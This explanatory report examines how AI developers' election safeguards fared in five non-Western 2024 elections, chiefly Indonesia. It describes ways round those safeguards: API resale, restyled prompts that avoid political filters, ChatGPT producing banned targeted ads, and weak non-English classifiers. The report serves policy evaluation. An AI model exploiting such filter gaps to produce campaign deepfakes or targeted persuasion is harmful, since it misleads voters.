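# How AI developers' election safeguards performed outside Western democracies

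## The 2024 elections and the safeguards that were promised

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. ChatGPT brought it to the general public at the end of 2022, and 2024 was the first big election year in which any campaign worker, prankster or foreign propagandist could use it. According to the Munich Security Conference (2024), more than four billion people in over 40 countries could vote that year. The main worry was deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. A fake recording of a leading candidate had circulated two days before Slovakia's 2023 election. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a synthetic voice, built from recordings of President Biden, urged them to stay at home.

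Two groups of companies promised safeguards. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs build the models and tools. Platforms such as TikTok, YouTube and X distribute what people make with them. Meta and Google do both. Most public information about how the promises turned out concerns the United States and Europe, although most people who voted in 2024 lived elsewhere.

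### Five elections in four months

| Country | Voting in 2024 | Registered voters | Languages | Main apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 8 February | 128 million | Urdu and English official; Punjabi, Pashto, Sindhi and others widely spoken | WhatsApp, YouTube, Facebook, TikTok |
| Indonesia | 14 February | 204.8 million | Indonesian, with several hundred regional languages | WhatsApp, Instagram, TikTok, Facebook |
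| India | 19 April to 1 June | nearly 980 million | Hindi and English in federal government; 22 languages listed in the constitution | WhatsApp, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook (no TikTok since 2020) |
| South Africa | 29 May | about 28 million | 12 official languages, among them Zulu, Xhosa, Afrikaans and English | WhatsApp, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube |
| Mexico | 2 June | about 98 million | Spanish, with 68 recognised indigenous languages | WhatsApp, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok |

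India's electorate was about 35 times the size of South Africa's, and about 646 million Indians voted, according to the Election Commission of India's *Lok Sabha Elections 2024* (2025). They voted in seven phases, with the count on 4 June (The Hindu, 2024). A fake that appeared in the first week could therefore keep misleading voters for another five weeks. Indonesia voted in a single day, and its electoral roll had 204,807,222 people, according to Tempo's *Over 204 Million Voters in 2024 General Elections' Electoral Roll, KPU Declares* (2023).

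In Pakistan, the state restricted some of what voters could see. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Pakistan General Election* (2024) reported a shutdown of mobile services on polling day and disruptions to social media on 17 December, 7 January and 20 January. On each of those three dates, PTI, the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, was holding an online event. If a clip failed to spread in Pakistan, the cause may have been these restrictions rather than anything an AI company did.

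"Outside Western democracies" is a rough label for these five countries. It separates them from the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. But Mexico borders the United States and votes in a European language that the large models handle well, and many people would call it Western. India and South Africa are established democracies where English is an official language. The five are alike in that the firms whose safeguards are at issue have their headquarters, and most of their regulators, elsewhere.

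### From request to voter

A developer's first safeguard against election misuse, such as a fake clip of a candidate announcing that polling has moved to the following day, is its usage policy. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), a collection of reports that companies wrote about themselves, OpenAI said that its policy prohibited political campaigning, impersonating officials and misrepresenting how voting works. ElevenLabs said that it banned the impersonation of candidates. A policy can't stop someone who ignores it, but it gives the developer grounds for its further safeguards.

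The next safeguard is the content filter. A classifier, a model that scores a request or an output for a type of violation, can block the volunteer's prompt or the finished clip. Developers also train the main model to refuse. OpenAI reported training its systems to reject requests for images of real people, and ElevenLabs has a "no-go" list of voices that its cloning tool should not copy. The list protects only the people on it, and ElevenLabs's description, "major candidates and other political figures", leaves it unclear whether a candidate for a provincial seat in Punjab would be included.

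If the clip gets made anyway, the developer can investigate the account and ban it to prevent another, but by then the clip is already circulating. ElevenLabs sells cloning only to customers with verified contact and billing details, so it can trace a clip to an account and then warn the user, delete the voice, ban the account or go to the authorities. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) described warning users first, then suspending them in extreme cases after a human review. OpenAI's public threat reports come from this kind of investigation and cover covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion by people who hide who they are.

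The developer can also add a provenance label to a file when creating it. The label can be a signed record attached to the file under an industry standard called C2PA, or a hidden watermark such as Google's SynthID. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the company now uses both on images because the record can hold more information and the watermark can survive a screenshot. Voters see neither until a platform reads and displays it. Meta began labelling images from other companies' generators in May 2024, and TikTok began reading C2PA records the same month. By then, Pakistan and Indonesia had voted, and India was halfway through its election.

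Once the volunteer uploads the clip, control passes from the developer to the platform. Platform review can mean requiring uploaders to disclose AI content, detecting it automatically, or having fact-checkers assess the post. If fact-checkers rule against it, Meta shows the post to fewer people and adds context. Since January 2024, Meta has also required political advertisers to disclose realistic AI content, and it rejects advertisements when it finds they lack the disclosure. The last resort is a takedown, in which the platform removes the post, advertisement or account under its own rules or because a court or regulator orders it.

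A determined volunteer can get around much of this protection. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has no account to suspend and no dependable filter. When outside software uses a model through a connection called an API, another company sits between the developer and the user, who may never learn whose policy applies. Indonesian campaign tools worked this way. WhatsApp, a leading app in all five countries, encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them in transit, and ordinary platform review does not happen there. US Senator Mark Warner tried to close the API gap in a letter to companies, which his office published as *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). The letter asks developers to require provenance marks in the licences of firms that resell their models.

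### The Munich accord

The industry made its joint promise on 16 February 2024, eight days after Pakistan voted and two days after Indonesia did. Twenty companies signed at the launch, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The Munich Security Conference now lists 27 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Stability AI, TikTok and X. Midjourney and Telegram are not listed, and no signatory has its headquarters in any of the five countries.

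The text, published as the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), deals with "Deceptive AI Election Content". It defines this as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that misinform voters about when, where and how they can vote. Signatories made eight commitments "through 2024":

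- develop technology to mark or identify AI content
- assess their models for the risk of election deception
- seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms
- seek to "appropriately address" what they detect
- share good practice and tools with one another
- tell the public how they handle such content
- keep talking to civil society and academics around the world
- support public education

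The accord's definition leaves out text, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date. The accord also excludes models meant mainly for business customers, which is a large exception because so much campaign software runs on another company's model. Platforms have to act only on content "intended for public distribution", which hardly covers messages in a family WhatsApp group. The accord contains no commitment about which countries or languages the safeguards will serve. It mentions languages once, in a passage on how AI can help defenders work across many of them.

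The accord has no penalties, no auditor and no reporting requirement. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" when they appeared and pointed out that they offered no way to measure progress.

### Whether the signatories kept their word

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories in May 2024 to ask what they had done. Twenty replied and four did not, according to his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). He found clear policies and a good deal of testing before release, but "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement".

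The fullest assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The Center rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported, based on the replies to Warner, the progress updates of September 2024 and answers to its own questions in December. Fewer than half of the companies filed a progress update, and only 12 of the 27 answered in December. Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded in every round.

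These ratings mostly measure how much companies disclosed. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepts every company claim as true without checking it. Nearly two thirds of the "not met" ratings record only that a company sent no report. Google received "met" on public education for its long letter to Warner and "partially met" on the same commitment for its shorter progress update. In the Brennan Center (2025) table of individual ratings, Anthropic did well on testing its models and enforcing its policy, but failed on public education because it had not mentioned the subject. The ratings do not assess performance by country, so a company could receive full marks even if its filter had never worked in Urdu.

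Frazier (2025) is more generous. In *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, he partly credits the developers' voluntary measures for the calm of 2024 and wants governments to make them compulsory. His evidence comes mostly from the developers' own reports and is mostly American. One tool he praises is Clio, which Anthropic uses to spot misuse by sorting conversations with its Claude model into topics. Anthropic first used it on elections for the US vote in November, after all five countries above had finished voting.

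The commitments lapsed at the end of 2024. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) argued for a successor with concrete benchmarks. It cited as a model the Santa Clara Principles, a transparency standard for social media under which companies disclose enforcement numbers and the error rates of their automated decisions. The conference held a roundtable. By March 2026 Warner was asking 17 companies for new public commitments ahead of the US midterms, and the response was patchy. Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) found detailed plans from OpenAI and Anthropic, an election statement from Meta that did not cover its own AI models, no update from Microsoft and no clear election policy at Elon Musk's xAI.

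### What counts as performance

Since neither the accord nor its assessors measured results, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and it answers four different questions.

Coverage means whether a safeguard applied in a country at all. Anthropic's pop-up directing Claude users to official voting information started in the United States and reached the European Union in May 2024. Its tests of Claude for election misuse covered more countries. The company names India, South Africa and Mexico among the places whose elections it prepared for, but not Pakistan or Indonesia. The gap in coverage between Western democracies and other countries has narrowed only a little since then. In October 2026, OpenAI was supplying live vote counts for the United States and Brazil, but it offered its special service for registration and polling places only in the United States.

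The block rate is the share of forbidden requests or posts that a safeguard stops:

block rate = violations stopped ÷ violations attempted

Speed is the time between publication and action. Platforms may prefer to measure from the complaint, but a clip removed two hours after a complaint may have been up for three days. Reach is the number of people who saw the material before that action. For influence operations, researchers often use the Breakout Scale, published by Brookings, which grades how far a campaign has spread from one (lowest) to six.

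Company reports and outside tests tend to disagree about how well the safeguards worked, and both can be accurate. A developer sees the accounts, refused requests and bans, so it can report the violations it caught, but it cannot count the ones it missed. Ten thousand refusals might be nearly all the prohibited requests people made, or a tenth of them. A worldwide total also doesn't show how many requests were in Hindi or Zulu.

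Outside testers have the opposite problem. They know exactly how many forbidden prompts they entered and how many produced usable fakes. But they choose the prompts themselves, the sample is usually small, and the result holds only for one version of one product in the week of the test. A test that produces a fake also does not show that any real campaign did the same, or that the developer would not have banned the account a day later. It is even harder for outsiders to measure how far fakes spread. Meta has shut down CrowdTangle, the tool researchers used to follow posts as they spread, and X has priced most researchers out of its data. On WhatsApp, they have to rely largely on what users choose to share with them.

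## Bans on campaigning in usage policies, and their test in Indonesia

The Munich accord dealt only with deception. In early 2024, OpenAI, Midjourney and Anthropic went further and banned customers from using their tools for any election campaigning, even honest campaigning. Indonesia voted five weeks after OpenAI updated its rules. The country's presidential campaigns used the tools anyway, and several of the people responsible described the work to reporters under their own names.

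### The rules in early 2024

OpenAI's new usage policy, which took effect on 10 January 2024, banned political campaigning and lobbying, including "generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics" (quoted in Mozilla, 2024). In a post five days later, OpenAI (2024) said it was still trying to learn how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion, and would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more. It also banned applications that discourage voting and chatbots that pretend to be candidates or local governments. It relied on its image model, DALL·E, to refuse requests for pictures of politicians.

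OpenAI was worried about persuasion as well as lies, so its ban on campaigning covered even a truthful speech if a model had tailored it to one group of voters.

OpenAI's earlier rules on campaigning were less clear. Its 2023 policy banned high volumes of campaign material, material aimed at particular demographics, and campaign chatbots, but made an exception for grassroots advocacy groups, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, then told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow". A customer quoted the interview on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, and asked what counted as scaled.

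Duffy (2024), in *AI in Context*, quoted Midjourney's shorter terms as forbidding images "for political campaigns, or to try to influence the outcome of an election". The clause has no exception for small campaigns or for candidates who want images of themselves.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using Claude for political advocacy, lobbying, or targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums. Two days after Indonesia voted, Anthropic explained that candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that posed as them. Anthropic had less need for a rule on pictures of politicians because Claude produced only text.

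Other large companies banned less. Google told reporters that it did not restrict campaigning with its Bard chatbot beyond banning misinformation, according to Reuters' *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia holds largest election since boom* (2024). Microsoft's election rule for its Bing image generator targeted "intentionally deceptive" content. Bing's generator ran on OpenAI's DALL·E, so the rules for using the same model depended on which company's website the customer visited.

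Indonesian regulation added little to the developers' bans. Eight months before the vote, The Jakarta Post reported in *KPU won't regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies* (2023) that the election commission would not regulate the use of AI in campaigns. The government still had no binding rules on AI tools when the campaign ended.

### Enforcement in an app and through an API

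On its own app, a developer can see who holds the account, what they ask for and what they receive. It can train the model to refuse campaign requests and give it standing instructions to do so. Midjourney is especially well placed to enforce a ban. Its *Community Guidelines* now limit each person to one account and allow almost nobody API access, and the company automatically blocks some text and image inputs. Users' pictures are also public by default under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026). Purpose is harder to judge, because the same request can be the start of a campaign poster or a birthday card.

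Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with Mozilla, tested the ban on the day OpenAI explained it. Using an ordinary paid ChatGPT account, he asked for personalised advertisements for the US election, aimed at different types of voter. He got them in about five minutes, without any tricks in the wording, and concluded that OpenAI had not trained or instructed the model to follow its own campaign rule. This was one session in English, and OpenAI could have flagged the account later. OpenAI had also referred in its explanation to people who "build applications", so asking ChatGPT for a few advertisements was a less clear breach than Mozilla suggested. But the Washington Post had also got past the 2023 version of the ban.

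An API makes enforcement harder. Suppose a company sells candidates a speech-writing app that turns their answers to some questions into instructions for the model and displays the reply. The candidates have no account with the model's developer, which sees only one business customer and a stream of instructions. An instruction to write a two-minute speech on fertiliser prices for rice farmers need not mention an election. The app's website would show that the speech is for a campaign, but the developer has no automatic reason to look there.

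The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that the company required applications to get its approval before launch until October 2022. Two weeks after that requirement ended, it stopped requiring them to register and switched to automated and manual monitoring. In 2024 a spokesperson described the same approach to Biddle in *When AI brings 'ugly things' to democracy*, saying that automated systems and human reviewers look for violations on the API and that OpenAI may suspend the customer. Its privacy terms for businesses allowed it to keep API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, so reviewers had stored traffic to search.

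Once a developer has identified such an app, API access makes the ban easier to enforce. Suspending one business customer cuts off every campaign that uses the app, at least until its owner connects it to another model.

### The Indonesian campaigns

Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister, had already lost two presidential elections as a fiery nationalist. He is a former special forces commander whom the military dismissed in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he has always denied. For the 2024 election, his campaign presented him as *gemoy*, Indonesian slang for cute and cuddly. Its main image was a chubby-cheeked cartoon of Prabowo, made with Midjourney, that showed him making Korean-style finger hearts and cradling his cat, Bobby. The cartoon appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers across the country. Reuters counted about 19 billion TikTok views for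 posts tagged #Prabowo, including posts without the cartoon.

The campaign's supporters had commissioned the artist Lusi Yulistia to draw Prabowo and his running mate with Midjourney. She knew about the rule. "It's true the application has limitations regarding political content," she told Reuters, but she said she used it only to turn an original photo into a certain theme. Restyling a photo is an ordinary use of an image generator, and the request need not mention an election. Still, Midjourney could have blocked a candidate's face or name. It did so for Joe Biden and Donald Trump the month after Indonesia voted, according to Associated Press' *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*.

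Nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that OpenAI's technology powered many of the AI tools in the election. All three presidential campaigns had some:

- Prabowo's volunteers had PrabowoGibran.ai, which helped 15,000 "cyber troop" members track opinion online and share AI-made art. Their national coordinator, Anthony Leong, said that it combined OpenAI's technology with in-house software.
- Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta, had a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about his policies.
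- Ganjar Pranowo, the candidate of the largest party in parliament, had a dashboard that collected online data, predicted talking points and sent alerts about him.

In December, Prabowo's team had also launched a chatbot, but soon withdrew it because it gave Indonesia's state ideology seven pillars instead of five. OpenAI's rules played no part in the withdrawal.

The clearest conflict with OpenAI's policy came from Pemilu.AI (*pemilu* means general election), a commercial product that political consultant Yose Rizal presented in Jakarta on 20 July 2023. He called it the first "generative AI technology-based campaign platform in the world", according to Tempo's *Artificial Intelligence-based Campaign Platform PEMILU.AI Launched for 2024 General Elections* (2023). Razak's *Introducing Pemilu.AI, an artificial intelligence platform for legislative candidate to plan campaign* describes it as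 meant to do the work of a professional political consultant for candidates for national and regional legislatures.

The app combined demographic data about a constituency with material from social media and news sites. Candidates entered their priorities and chose how they wanted to come across, with "humble" and "religious" the most popular choices. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then produced local campaign strategies and speeches, and the app also offered slogans and social media posts. Rizal said he had sold the service to 700 legislative candidates, but Reuters could not confirm the number.

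When Reuters asked about OpenAI's rules, Rizal said Pemilu.AI did not engage "in the creation of political campaigns" and only supported candidates' decisions. That is hard to reconcile with how he had launched it. He also said he had worked closely with Microsoft, which hosted Pemilu.AI on its cloud service, to make sure it complied with regulations. Microsoft would not comment. Rizal was already testing a version on Google's AI, after Google's sales staff approached him, and planned to offer the app in India next. Since Google did not ban campaigning, OpenAI's ban would probably not have put him out of business.

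### OpenAI's review

OpenAI told Reuters that it was investigating the tools the agency had identified, and that a first review had found "no evidence" of its technology being used in the election.

This is difficult to believe as an account of what happened in Indonesia. Rizal had named the two models his app used, and Leong had named OpenAI as a supplier. Either man could have exaggerated, since a link to ChatGPT's maker was good advertising, but staff from rival campaigns described the same supplier. More likely, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the traffic. Some of it may also have gone through Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Reuters did not report which route Pemilu.AI used. Duffy thought it "probable" that OpenAI's understanding of how people used its models around the world was inaccurate.

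OpenAI updated its page on the 2024 elections in May, October and November with news about the United States and the European Parliament. None of the updates mentions Indonesia or the result of the investigation, though OpenAI may have closed an account without announcing it. Midjourney did not answer Reuters.

Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) counted about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year but gave no breakdown by country, so it is unclear how many, if any, involved Indonesia.

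### The Dean Phillips chatbot

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had acted quickly against a campaign tool in the United States. Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. The start-up Delphi used OpenAI's technology to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Phillips's voice. Its disclaimer, quoted by htxt (2024), called it a "fun educational tool" and warned that it might say things that were wrong.

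OpenAI banned Delphi in January 2024, the same month it introduced the new rules. Biddle writes that OpenAI acted only after the Washington Post had reported on the bot. She attributes the bot to Phillips's campaign, but according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, Delphi's client was a super PAC, an outside group that may raise unlimited money to support a candidate. OpenAI had already enforced its position on politics in some form in 2023, when it stepped in over the way another company advertised ChatGPT for political use, as Futurism reported.

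In both countries journalists found the tools and OpenAI responded to their questions. It banned the American developer, while its only known response on Indonesia was the first review. Part of the difference may come from the rules, since Dean.Bot imitated a candidate, which OpenAI treated as a separate offence, and nobody reported that Anies's chatbot pretended to be Anies. OpenAI also had only one start-up to deal with in the American case. But the ban on campaign applications covered the Indonesian tools too, and they also had names and identifiable owners.

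Glenn Ellingson, a former Meta engineer who worked on platform abuse, told Biddle that knowing every local context well may be too expensive to be practical for a global company. He expected such companies to catch "the big stuff" and miss more in smaller countries and local races. That could explain why OpenAI overlooked an app for legislative candidates, but it is a weaker excuse for overlooking tools used by all three presidential campaigns in the world's third-largest democracy.

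The American ban may have achieved little, because the super PAC reportedly planned to rebuild the bot with an open-source model that OpenAI would not control.

### Whether open campaign use does harm

The *gemoy* cartoon deceived nobody about who was speaking, because Prabowo's side chose it and no voter could mistake it for a photograph. Duffy notes that many people would see nothing wrong with it, but that her own friends would disagree about where to draw the line if a campaign used a realistic avatar or did not disclose its use of AI.

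Supporters of the tools in Indonesia also argued that they made campaigning fairer, because a legislative candidate with little money could now buy help that only major contenders used to afford. Adriansyah, Lusi Yulistia's husband and fellow artist, said that "AI gets people interested" in politics. Rival campaigns seem to have agreed, or at least to have decided that they could not go without AI. Anies's and Ganjar's teams built their own tools, and Razi Thalib, who ran Anies's digital team, called further adoption "only natural".

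Luky Djani, a scholar at a university in Jakarta, saw harm to democracy even without deception. In *When Artificial Intelligence meet Artificial Democracy* (2024), he argued that campaigners were using AI to restyle their candidates and moving away from discussing policy and what constituents need. He thought this more dangerous in a young democracy where ties between patrons and followers still shape politics, and he wanted AI to serve people with little political power instead. His objection fits the cartoon of Prabowo well, because millions of young voters had not been born when Prabowo lost his military post, and many of them first encountered him as a cuddly grandfather.

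Djani makes an argument but does not measure how voters responded, and the evidence on their response is thin. A 19-year-old shopkeeper in East Jakarta told Reuters that she would vote for Prabowo mainly "because he's gemoy". In a January survey by the pollster Indikator Politik, more than 60 percent of Gen Z voters and 42 percent of millennials supported him. But he also had the implicit backing of a popular president, Joko Widodo, whose son was his running mate. The poll cannot separate the effect of the cartoon from the effect of that backing, and a human illustrator could have drawn the same picture.

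Golkar's deepfakes from January 2024 are harder to defend. The party, which backed Prabowo, released videos in which the late dictator Suharto urged Indonesians to vote for its candidates, and labelled them as AI-generated. A party official, Dara Nasution, told Reuters that the image came from Midjourney and another generator, Leonardo AI, and the voice from ElevenLabs' software and in-house technology. She called the videos "positive messages". TAPP, a Jakarta nonprofit that monitors elections, said they showed how AI could manipulate voters. The videos were still online a week before the vote.

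The label addressed the risk that viewers would think the footage was real, but Suharto could not agree to the endorsement. Amber Sinha of the Mozilla Foundation, quoted by Biddle, said of similar videos in India that it was one thing for a living politician to approve a synthetic version of himself and "quite another to resurrect a dead person and ascribe opinions to them". A rule that banned only deception could allow the Suharto videos as long as the label stayed on, but a rule requiring consent would not. Midjourney's ban on campaign images covered them regardless of labeling or consent.

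Most of the AI use that Reuters found was open campaigning. Three election watchers told the agency that they had not seen AI spread false information at scale, and Aribowo Sasmito, co-founder of the fact-checking group Mafindo, said that disinformation had been more limited than in 2019. Those judgements date from six days before the vote. If they are right, the companies' bans mostly failed to stop open campaigning, and whether that campaigning is harmful is disputed.

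There is also a case against keeping a ban that companies can't enforce evenly, because it mainly restrains campaigns that respect the terms and gives an advantage to competitors that don't. Duffy asks whether such a policy is better than none, and describes Midjourney's clause as more a statement of the company's values than a workable rule. When she searched for Midjourney and political campaigns, the top results included advertisements for services that would help customers break the clause.

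### The bans in late 2026

The three developers have since taken different paths, and only Anthropic has narrowed its ban to something close to deception.

In May 2024 Anthropic made its campaigning ban more detailed by adding rules on voter targeting and influence campaigns, and a later version of the policy forbade users from promoting any candidate, party or position. Most of the election violations it found in the United States in 2024 involved campaigning. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said the broad ban had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 it prohibited uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democracy, or that targeted voters.

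The section on elections no longer includes even the targeting rule. The current *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It bans mass messages that hide their artificial origin, fake statements by candidates, false information about voting and deceptive efforts to keep people from the polls. It has no general ban on personalising campaign messages, although its privacy rules limit how campaigns may gather the data. In 2024 Anthropic's policy prohibited creating campaign content, but the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists it among the legitimate requests on which it tests Claude, and Claude now scores lower for refusing.

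OpenAI has narrowed its ban to large-scale campaigning. Its *Usage policies* (2025) dropped the wording about demographics and listed political campaigning among prohibited uses, as does the version that took effect on 20 November 2026. A separate page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines political campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This definition is close to what Malfacini had told the New York Times. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for research, internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver, but not for mass emails, public chatbots or messages adapted to particular groups of voters, even if a person checks each one. OpenAI now says that the limits give society more time to adapt to AI.

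Its written rule on likenesses is also narrow, banning the use of a person's realistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A cartoon that the candidate approved would be allowed under that rule, but distributing it at scale as campaign material would break the rule against campaigning.

Midjourney's terms of May 2026 still contain the sentence that Duffy quoted in February 2024, and the *gemoy* cartoon would violate it today.

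The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies is easiest to see in how they apply to the Indonesian tools. The entries below are based on the policies' current wording, not on decisions by the companies.

| Use in Indonesia, 2024 | OpenAI's policy, late 2026 | Anthropic's policy, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches from Pemilu.AI for a candidate to deliver | Allowed if a person directs the drafting | Allowed if not misleading |
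| Pemilu.AI's social media posts for a constituency | Banned | Allowed if not misleading and not spread through fake accounts |
| Anies's WhatsApp chatbot | Banned | Allowed if it tells users that it is an AI |
| Ganjar's dashboard of talking points and alerts | Mostly allowed as internal analysis | Allowed, within the privacy rules |

OpenAI still bans much of what the Indonesian campaigns did, so it has to find tools that break the ban among its API customers. Since November 2026, it has required prior approval for services that give outsiders direct access to its models, but an app does not need approval merely because it uses those models for its own features. An app built like Pemilu.AI could therefore still launch without OpenAI reviewing it first.

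## Content filters in image and text models

A content filter checks one request at a time, so it can block a fake photograph of a candidate even when nobody at the company knows that a campaign asked for it. To enforce a ban on campaigning, by contrast, a developer has to find out what its customers are doing. A filter's success depends on how well its classifier separates forbidden requests from harmless ones in the user's language.

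### Scores and thresholds

The classifier scores each request, usually between 0 and 1, for every kind of violation it covers. The company chooses a threshold, and the software blocks any request that scores above it or sends it to a human reviewer. Image generators often check twice, as Saini explained in *How AI Generated Images Took Centre Stage In Telangana Elections* (2024). One filter checks the prompt before the model generates an image, and another checks the image before the user sees it, in case the first filter missed something.

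OpenAI offers its classifier free to other companies as the Moderation API. ElevenLabs uses it alongside its own tools, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). According to OpenAI's current developer guide, the classifier does not accept audio, so ElevenLabs can run it on the script for a voice clone but not on the recording.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories of violation, all forms of harassment, hate, crime, self-harm, sexual content or violence. None covers elections, politicians or deception. A request for a photograph of a candidate in a hospital bed would probably pass even if the classifier worked perfectly. A company that wants to stop such requests needs another filter, or a model trained to refuse them.

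Lowering a filter's threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a developer receives one million requests in each of two languages, and 1,000 in each break its rules. The filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests in both languages. It detects 90 percent of violations in the first language and 50 percent in the second.

| | First language | Second language |
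|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 900 | 500 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total sent to reviewers | 10,890 | 10,490 |
| Violations among the flagged requests | 1 in 12 | 1 in 21 |

Five times as many violations get through the filter in the second language, yet the reviewers' queue is only 4 percent shorter. Reviewers find 500 violations there, compared with 900 in the first language, but they cannot tell from the queue whether the filter is missing more violations or fewer people are attempting them. A manager comparing the two totals might even conclude that people in the second country attempt fewer violations. To find the 500 violations that got through, the company would have to pay people who know the language to read a sample of what the filter allowed, where only about one request in 2,000 is a violation.

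The company could also lower the threshold for the second language. If that raised detection to 90 percent and false alarms to 5 percent, reviewers would receive 50,850 requests, of which fewer than one in 50 would break the rules. If the company had no reviewers and blocked flagged requests automatically, it would refuse nearly 50,000 harmless ones.

### Filters in languages other than English

When Pakistan and Indonesia voted, the best-known classifiers worked mainly in English. In 2023, Meta had released Llama Guard, a classifier that other companies can download and run. Its first version covered only English, as Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyGuard*. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety filters in Polish, lists eight languages that Llama Guard later supported: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The list includes the main languages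 of Mexico and part of India, but not Indonesian, Urdu, Bengali or Zulu.

When OpenAI released a new classifier on 26 September 2024, it acknowledged that the old one had "limited support for non-English languages". Mexico, the last of the five countries to vote, had done so almost four months earlier. In OpenAI's test on a deliberately hard set of texts in 40 languages, the new version did better than the old one in 98 percent of the languages and improved the overall result by 42 percent. The largest gains were in the Indian languages Telugu (6.4-fold), Bengali (5.6-fold) and Marathi (4.6-fold).

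Such large multiples are possible only if the original scores were very low. OpenAI's measure of how well a classifier separates unsafe text from safe text has a maximum of 1. If the multiples refer to that measure, the old classifier scored no more than about 0.16 in Telugu, 0.18 in Bengali and 0.22 in Marathi. An app that relied on it during India's election had very weak filtering for tens of millions of voters. ChatGPT had additional protection because OpenAI also trained the chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

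The upgrade also helped in the other countries, since the new version did better in Indonesian and Spanish than the old one had in English. OpenAI also reported a 70 percent improvement for low-resource languages (those with little digital text to train on), such as Swati, an official language of South Africa.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the upgraded classifier with several others using F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100. Each cell below gives the English result first, then the result in other languages.

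| Classifier | Toxic text (RTP-LX) | Unsafe requests (XSafety) | Unsafe requests (MultiJail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 version | 88 / 74 | 58 / 22 | 83 / 67 |
| Google | 90 / 83 | 50 / 42 | 83 / 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49 / 45 | 61 / 26 | 80 / 78 |
| PolyGuard, largest Qwen version | 91 / 83 | 72 / 35 | 94 / 86 |

Every classifier in the table scored lower outside English, but the drops varied widely. On XSafety, OpenAI's classifier fell by 36 points and Google's by 9. Even PolyGuard, which Kumar and colleagues trained on 17 languages to close the gap, lost half its score on XSafety. The figures combine all the other languages, so they don't show how the classifiers did in any one of them, such as Hindi.

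*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports the worst results for an Indian language. It tested five freely available systems on hate speech in eleven languages, using cases that native speakers had written or checked. Some cases expressed hatred without slurs or insults. Others resembled hateful posts but were harmless, such as a post that quoted hate speech to condemn it. The Hindi cases were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is.

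Three of the five systems were guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request or reply is safe. They missed 1 to 15 percent of the hateful cases in English, 4 to 19 percent in Spanish, and 40 to 77 percent in romanised Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a gap of 13 to 24 points between these models' best and worst languages. The actual gaps between English and romanised Hindi were 39 to 69 points.

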